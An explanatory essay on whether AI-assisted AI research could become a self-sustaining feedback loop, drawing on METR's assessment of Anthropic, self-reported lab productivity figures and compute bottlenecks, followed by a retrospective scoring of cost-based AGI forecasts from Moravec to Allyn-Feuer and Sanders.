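Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first factor is 1. They put the last factor at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the condition to hold, the middle factor must therefore exceed $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

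To estimate how far current AI is from that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

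The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table below recalculates the ratio using three estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the last column, labour is assumed to account for a third of research effort, in line with an older estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Under that assumption, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

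| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Ratio if research effort rises fourfold | Ratio if only labour rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.39 |

The loop already sustains itself under the highest estimate of efficiency growth and the most generous reading of the staff survey. That combination is unlikely, partly because the tenfold estimate is more recent and research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year in that time. Still, the model gives ratios from 0.19 to 1.18 with no change in its structure. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

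### Running short of experiments

A fixed supply of chips for experiments could hold the ratio down. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If AI multiplied research labour by a hundred while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher, human or artificial, would have a hundredth as many chips for experiments.

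How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. A common formula for research effort $R$ from labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ is

$$R = \left[s\,L^{\rho} + (1-s)\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $s$ is labour's initial share and a lower $\rho$ makes it harder to substitute one for the other. The table starts with $L = E = 1$ and a labour share of one third, and keeps compute fixed.

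| Can thought replace experiments? | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poorly ($\rho = -1$) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Moderately ($\rho$ close to 0) | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit |
| Completely ($\rho = 1$) | 4 | 34 | no limit |

In the second row, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort by only half. The ratio between rounds falls well before labour becomes unlimited. Once labour has grown tenfold, a further 1% of labour adds only a seventh as much research effort as at the start, so a ratio that began at 1.1 would have fallen to about 0.16.

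Nobody knows which row is right. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be informative but expensive.

One reply to the compute objection is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. A laboratory that needs a third of the compute for the same result can run three times as many experiments. Another reply is that better researchers may waste fewer experiments. Neither reply helps much if the important experiments have to be about as large as the newest models, which keep growing.

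Some better methods may also be useless without more training compute, since the largest known improvements saved more compute at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Progress then stops until the developer gets more chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to keep scaling up. Developers with a fixed number of chips would have had more reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

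The number of chips isn't fixed in practice, either. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. This feedback loop through the market can add to a loop through research that is too weak by itself. The market loop is slower because data centres take time to build.

The argument for an explosion is that running many copies of an AI researcher will overcome these limits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, that perhaps only tens of top human researchers drive the biggest advances in AI. A company with an AI that good might run thousands or millions of copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A million copies would help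 greatly in the last two rows of the table but hardly at all in the first two.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the data on AI's contribution to AI research come from companies that benefit from impressive results, and all the figures in the next table are self-reported. The code figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the blogger desty summarises the results on training code and research decisions. The share of research that Claude leads is from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of spending on agents.

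| What the company measured | Earlier | Later | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a model (a skilled person gets about 4-fold) | 3-fold | 52-fold a year later | Anthropic |
| How often the model chose a better next step than the researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) | Anthropic |
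| Share of AI research that Claude "leads", as rated by Anthropic's own models | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (late August 2026) | OpenAI |

The original code must have been far from efficient to allow a 52-fold speed-up, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. METR tried a harder version of this kind of task with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Six AI models then started from the already optimised code, with up to $10,000 each, and made only small contributions.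 At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks low-hanging apples, which is very productive in a fresh orchard but much less so after people have picked there. To sustain a loop of self-improvement, an agent must find harder improvements each time, so results on code that people haven't already optimized are weak evidence that the ratio is close to 1.

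The code figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and each unit of research needs a fixed amount of both, even instant coding could at most double their output. Under these assumptions, they would have no use for eight times as much code, so either coding partly replaces other work or much of the new code adds little.

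Spending on agents is an input to research, so it doesn't measure how much progress they produce. OpenAI's researchers must expect some benefit, or they wouldn't use the agents so heavily. But in the condition above, more spending also raises $g_R$. If algorithmic efficiency doesn't grow faster in response, the return to research falls, and so does the ratio.

Staff surveys are no better as evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's researchers reported a median productivity gain of twofold with Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean gain of fourfold with Mythos Preview. He doubts that either gain was that large, because software engineers greatly overestimated their gains in an earlier METR trial. In a later trial, METR (2026) measured an effect of only 4% among newly recruited developers, with an interval that included zero. That figure may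 well be too low, because METR found that the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks with the most to gain.

Marcus objects on different grounds in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, arguing that Anthropic has shown only that people can write code faster, while general intelligence needs new ideas. Ramez Naam, in his September 2026 essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both objections are about what the systems can do by themselves. Faster human researchers could still raise the pace of progress, and METR went on to measure this.

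### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

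Zvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which helped mainly by assisting human researchers. The unreleased models matter to the result because Zvi thinks the public ones alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

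A doubled pace doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. If feedback has settled down, each unit of progress from other causes eventually leads to $1 + q + q^2 + \dots$ units in total, so the pace is $1/(1-q)$ times what it would be without feedback. If AI caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration, $q$ is about 0.47, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of $q$ between 0.23 and 0.67. These values are close to the estimates based on the staff survey, and all are below the threshold.

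The feedback may also not have stabilized yet. A loop with a ratio above 1 would pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated, so one year of data can't distinguish the two cases. If chips and staff grow as before and the pace levels off, the ratio is below 1, but if the pace keeps rising, the ratio is probably above 1.

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute over the next 12 months. That counts against the view that scarce experiments already hold the ratio down. But METR wasn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

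Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

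Before METR's report came out, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, but METR disagreed about how close Anthropic was to one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

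Staff reported gains much larger than the twofold pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain in labour would raise research effort only about 2.3-fold, assuming labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments don't increase.

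The acceleration may also be narrow. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that it might apply only to tasks a computer can grade. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Improving algorithms is a task with clear scores, so AI could get better at it rapidly while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. The self-improvement loop would then run quickly without producing most of the abilities that forecasters of general intelligence are waiting for.

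Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models instead of internal ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They agree that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly, and find that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A billion dollars for a day's work

Suppose a new system can do the work of a good AI researcher, but each day of that work costs $1 billion. A sceptic might say it can't start an intelligence explosion because nobody could afford to run it often enough.

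This claim is right about ordinary research. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200, so the $1 billion needed to run the system for a day would pay for about 830,000 days of human work. Running the system every day for a year would cost $365 billion. A laboratory that bought the system's time instead of hiring people would do less research, so the ratio between rounds would be close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by defining AI as able to automate research only if it matches human researchers at equal cost.

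Distillation wouldn't let the system speed up its own improvement either, because it needs many examples, and a thousand days of the system's work would cost $1 trillion. By contrast, ten thousand of o3's solutions to hard puzzles would cost about $100 million.

The objection fails if the system can discover something that people can't. A laboratory that spends $20 billion a year on training would recover the $1 billion within a year if the discovery cut its training costs by 5%. A feedback loop also requires each discovery to make the next one easier. If each discovery made the system 10% cheaper to run, the first twenty rounds would cost about $8.8 billion in total and the twenty-first would cost $122 million. A few companies could afford that if the system kept making discoveries of the same size.

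Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the system's own work. A price of $1 billion a day would have to fall about 830,000-fold to match the cost of a human researcher. That would take about six years if the price fell tenfold a year, and more than twelve if it fell threefold. For ordinary research, then, the high price would delay the start of a loop by years, and the system would still need a ratio above 1 once its price had fallen that far.

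## Checking forecasts that were based on cost

People have used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive since the 1970s, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Other forecasts extend to 2043 or beyond. We can't score those yet, but we can compare their assumptions about prices and methods with what has happened since they were made.

### Forecasts that have come due

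Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer prices to the year when such a machine would be affordable. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina. It handles about ten images of a million points each second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per point. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take

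$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 100{,}000 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

This estimate had risen over the years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he put the requirement at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort like the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". *Mind Children* (1988) raised the requirement to 10 trillion. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the requirement to 100 trillion, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

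The hardware forecasts did well. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. By 2022, according to Boaz Barak's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a chip with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second rented for about $1 an hour. That peak speed is thirty times Moravec's 1988 requirement, although the chip's operations are simpler than the ones he had in mind.

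Human-level intelligence didn't arrive with the hardware. The 1978 forecast failed, but the 1988 forecast in *Mind Children* is harder to judge. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats it as predicting strong AI around 2010, which would mean it failed. Other readers think the 2010 date referred only to hardware and that Moravec expected machines to match people around 2030 or later, in which case the forecast is still open.

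*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* states the premise behind all these dates, that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. By 2004, computers had reached the power that Moravec estimated in 1988 would be enough, but nobody knew what program to run on them. For decades, AI researchers' computers got cheaper without getting faster. Moravec recalls that they stayed at about a million operations a second for some 35 years, until around 1990. The price of that speed fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody.

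Moravec also misjudged who would pay to develop AI. In his 1998 paper, he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real humans were available, so AI would have to wait until a machine "brain" cost about $1,000. Yet the same paper describes large computers that train programs for many cheap robots to copy. Developers now spread the cost of training through this kind of copying, which gave them a reason to spend heavily long before they had a human-level system.

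Ryan Carey made a forecast about compute itself. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the roughly tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI had reported could continue before an experiment became unaffordable. If $g_C$ is the yearly growth of compute and $g_P$ the yearly fall in its price, both in tenfold steps, then

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{spending limit} / \text{present cost})}{g_C - g_P}$$

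Carey estimated that the largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, cost $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of national output. With $g_C = 1.03$ and $g_P$ between 0.08 and 0.25, a company would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government in 4.5 to 5.5. Carey's own figures are slightly longer (3.7 to 4.6 and 4.9 to 6.0) because he entered years per tenfold rise instead of tenfold rises per year. If special hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, he thought the trend could last about ten years.

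Carey was right that training compute wouldn't keep growing as fast as OpenAI had measured. Brockman had told Congress that he expected the trend to continue for five years, which Carey called a bold prediction. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* reports a 2022 finding that training compute had doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year, since deep learning began. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for language models since 2020. But the 2022 figure also covers the years OpenAI studied, so OpenAI may have overestimated the original growth rate. In that case, the lower figures are weak evidence about whether Carey's spending limits were right.

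Those limits now look low. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. The comparison is loose because their investment pays for many experiments and for serving customers, but a limit based on 2017 research budgets was soon outdated. Lohn and Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar argument in 2022 and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun, but compute kept growing quickly.

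Carey also compared the trend with the compute needed to simulate a brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day), and the lowest, which used a figure from Moravec, was 200. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860, so by the lowest estimate it had more than enough compute to match an 18-year-old. Carey said this would require an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't have. He also argued that AGI was more than six years away if it was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet. That prediction held, because AGI had not arrived by July 2024, when the six years ended.

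### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using several biological "anchors" that ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all animal brains throughout evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods. *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

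Scott Alexander reviews the forecast in hindsight in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He draws on a 2025 check by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to test Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The table shows the yearly growth factors, with the first entry calculated from the other two in its column.

| | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
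| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error in effective compute came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She reduced this to 1.3-fold because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI.

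If she had kept the 1.7, her forecast for growth in effective compute would have risen only to about 4.7-fold a year. Most of the error therefore came from applying a rate for image recognition to frontier AI. Alexander's explanation is that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks because researchers have already found the simple improvements. Studies of AI prices show the same contrast between old and new levels of performance.

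Cotra's forecast covers a very large distance. Alexander puts it at about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the $10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3. Crossing it takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

from 2020. This simple version doesn't reproduce her date of 2052, because she used a range of requirements, but it shows how much the growth rate matters. Crox's correction had a similar effect on Davidson's version, moving its median from 2043 to 2030.

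Alexander takes some comfort from this, since one or two better inputs would have given a forecast close to today's expectations. But those expectations are themselves forecasts, and nobody knows yet whether the model's central compute requirement is right. The corrected model is also sensitive to its new inputs. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would be covered by about 2034 if efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year, as one estimate has it, or by about 2028 if it improves 10-fold, as another does.

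Yudkowsky objected to the method in 2021, before anyone could check the inputs. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new ways of building AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't capture. He also argued that people would have a strong incentive to find a new approach if the current one couldn't succeed until the 2050s. He therefore expected AI earlier than Cotra did, either because deep learning would work sooner than she thought or because something else would replace it. He gave few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious 50–50 bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

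Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right about the direction but that the new approach never came, since progress has mostly followed measurable trends in compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models were the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter defends Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace training compute for long.

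This part of the dispute is mostly about what to call the change. A forecast that assumes slow improvement in methods will be late whether developers find one large improvement or many small ones. The essay's more useful argument is that errors partly cancel when someone multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about $2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$. But Cotra's largest error was in a yearly rate, which compounds. A rate that is too low by a factor of 2.3 each year produces an error of more than 20,000-fold in twelve years, and averaging over more anchors doesn't correct it.

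Treating the rates as ranges would have improved the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, criticised the model for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, which made its forecast too certain. Nostalgebraist had also noticed that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers, though his main objection was to her reliance on Moore's law.

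### What scaling alone would cost

Other forecasters estimated what general intelligence, or simply better benchmark scores, would cost using the methods of the day. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that progress in areas such as image recognition depended heavily on more computing power. They concluded that continuing this way would become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, so further progress would need much more efficient methods.

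Since then, developers have found more efficient methods and also spent far more. This is compatible with the argument, which was a warning about what would happen if methods stayed the same, but it counts against predictions based on that warning that progress would stop. A proper test would compare the predicted cost of reaching each lower error rate with the actual cost. The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's score isn't enough, because lower error rates might have stayed expensive.

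In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) calculated a cost of about 200 years of world output. For the calculation, Liu imagined a judge who reads text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, and it gives less when the model's predictions are closer to human writing. Halving the removable part of the model's error about doubles the amount of text the judge needs to detect the machine.

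Liu sets the standard for AGI at scientific papers that pass peer review, which requires text about 27 times longer than GPT-4 could sustain. The removable error therefore has to fall 27-fold. With an exponent of 0.153 from the Chinchilla scaling law, the extra compute needed is

$$27^{1/0.153} \approx 2 \text{ billion times}$$

Liu assumed that GPT-4 had cost $10 million to train, so the new model would cost $20 quadrillion. Even if the world spent half its output on the project and that output grew 2% a year, paying for it would take about 110 years. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

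The price depends on using the methods and hardware of 2023. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will have grown two-billion-fold in about nine years. Better methods alone, at threefold a year, would take about twenty years to produce the same growth. A cost of 200 years of output therefore doesn't imply a wait of anything like 200 years. These figures don't forecast when AGI will arrive, because the scaling law may not hold over nine orders of magnitude.

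The estimate is also sensitive to the exponent. Raising it from 0.153 to 0.2 reduces the extra compute from a factor of two billion to a factor of 14 million, and the cost to less than a year and a half of world output. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach*, the method Liu was explaining, presents its results as an upper bound, because a system could write good papers without imitating human text so closely that no judge could tell the difference.

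Liu's narrower conclusion looks sound so far, since developers have added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of relying only on larger text predictors. *Intelligence Test* (2025) makes a similar forecast using a different measure, the number of times a system fails before it finds a solution. It predicts that scaling present technology to autonomy on general tasks would require H100 chips worth more than Apple.

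Barak's estimates, also from 2022, were more moderate. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much to train, so he expected training to cost about $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He expected the 10-trillion-parameter model to cost $100 to $1,000 an hour to run if it had to reason like a person. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 did 45-minute software tasks for about $13 an hour in 2025. Barak's estimate hasn't failed, because it was for a much more general worker, but the price of useful reasoning fell faster than scaling model size would suggest.

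### Human work at $25 an hour by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a much higher standard. By 2043, AI and robots would have to be in wide use and able to do nearly all valuable human tasks for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each if the earlier ones were met, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. They gave the lowest chance, 16%, to the condition that running costs would fall far enough.

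They estimated that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second and might rent for $2.50 an hour at scale, so an AI that needed as much computation as a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The price would have to fall at least 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to provide a factor of 10 to 100, so software would have to provide a factor of at least 1,000.

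Cotra had used a brain estimate of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, sometimes with a tenfold margin. With $10^{15}$, the same calculation gives a cost of $2.50 an hour, already a tenth of the target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought her figure was far too low because real neurons are much more complex than artificial ones and compute even when they don't fire. This disagreement changes the estimated price by a factor of at least 100,000, far more than any plausible disagreement over chip prices would.

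In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the discussion of the forecast, a commenter objected that existing AI already contradicted the forecasters' estimate. If a biological neuron were worth millions of artificial operations, the commenter argued, GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, and computers should be nowhere near human performance at vision. One of the forecasters replied that they didn't believe GPT-3 was comparable to such a small brain. They said AI was already better than people at some tasks, but they expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven.

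Current agents support the commenter's position. At $2.50 per H100-hour, GPT-5's $13 would rent about five chips for an hour, which provide roughly 1/20,000 of the computation in the forecasters' lower estimate for the brain. Even if half the attempts fail, the system does some skilled work with thousands of times less computation than that estimate. But these are software tasks, and people may use only a small part of the brain's computation for them. An AI that could also nurse patients and repair roofs might need much more.

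Their hardware forecast may also prove too low. They extrapolated growth in chip performance per dollar of about 27% a year, or roughly 38-fold over 15 years. At Epoch AI's estimate of 50% a year, the gain would be about 440-fold. Neither rate is guaranteed, and chip rental prices rose in 2026.

Even if running costs were certain to fall far enough, their overall probability for 2043 would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%, because the other nine conditions would still apply. Sanders later guessed 3% for 2053, and the two forecasters gave 41% for 2100. Their forecast also doesn't rule out very capable but expensive AI long before 2043, because it covers only affordable AI that does nearly everything.

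### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Cost premise | Prediction | By late 2026 | What held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Computing power could rise a millionfold in ten years | Human equivalence perhaps in the 1980s | Failed | The hardware was late, and compute wasn't enough |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computer prices would keep falling | Brain-level supercomputer before 2010; human-level AI around 2010 or 2030, depending on the reading | Hardware forecast correct; AI forecast failed or open | Hardware held; the link to ability failed in 2010 |
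| Carey, 2018 | Experiments would become unaffordable | Tenfold yearly growth would end within 3.5 to 10 years | Correct | The trend slowed; the spending limits look low |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Open | Spending and chip prices were close; algorithmic efficiency was far too low |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Better scores would need much more compute | Progress along the same lines would become unsustainable | Not tested as stated | Methods didn't stay the same |
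| Liu, 2024 | AGI by scaling alone would cost 200 years of world output | The first AGI won't be a scaled-up GPT | Open, but plausible | The price leaves out better methods and hardware |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Matching a brain would cost at least $250,000 an hour | 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 | Open | The brain estimate seems too high for some skilled work |

Except in Moravec's early forecasts, wrong assumptions about hardware caused smaller errors than wrong assumptions about methods or about the link between compute and ability. Forecasts that held methods constant, or assumed they would improve too slowly, made general intelligence look too expensive or too distant. Errors about the link between compute and ability went in both directions. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power made human-level AI look close in 1978, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use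 a much higher estimate that makes it look nearly unaffordable.

Forecasters can therefore expect a cost estimate to be too high if it leaves out better methods, although this expectation could be wrong if methods start to improve more slowly than they have in recent years. If an estimate depends on the brain's computing power, that alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low, because published figures for the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a million or more.

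### What a fair test would need

Seven well-known forecasts can't establish how reliable cost is as an indicator. People remember them because they were influential or strikingly wrong. Several use the same data or were written in response to one another, and two are Moravec's. Few of the predicted dates have passed, and even three correct forecasts out of three would prove little, since a method that is right half the time would do that one time in eight. The scores also depend on how the forecasts are interpreted afterwards, such as whether Moravec's 2010 date referred to a computer or a mind.

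To test cost-based forecasts fairly, researchers would collect every one made in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and set the scoring rules before anyone looked at the outcomes. Each forecast would need a probability, a date and a named test of ability. The researchers would then compare its score with that of a simple alternative, such as extending the trend in test results without looking at cost. If knowing the cost didn't improve the forecasts, cost would have no value as an indicator, even if the hardware estimates were accurate.

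Checking these forecasts would also require many outcomes, because one outcome can strongly favor one forecast while the opposite outcome would only slightly favor the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the judges of the contest they entered put it between about 10% and 45%. If AGI arrives by then, a judge who said 10% will have given that outcome 25 times as much probability as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If it doesn't, they will have given that outcome only 1.1 times as much probability as the judge did, and nobody will know that until 2043.

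Forecasts over shorter periods would produce evidence sooner. For dozens of tests, researchers could record predictions of the lowest cost of reaching a set score a year later and of the best score at any price. Within a few years they would have hundreds of results, enough to show whether cost helps to predict progress on tests. They would still need separate evidence linking test scores to general intelligence.
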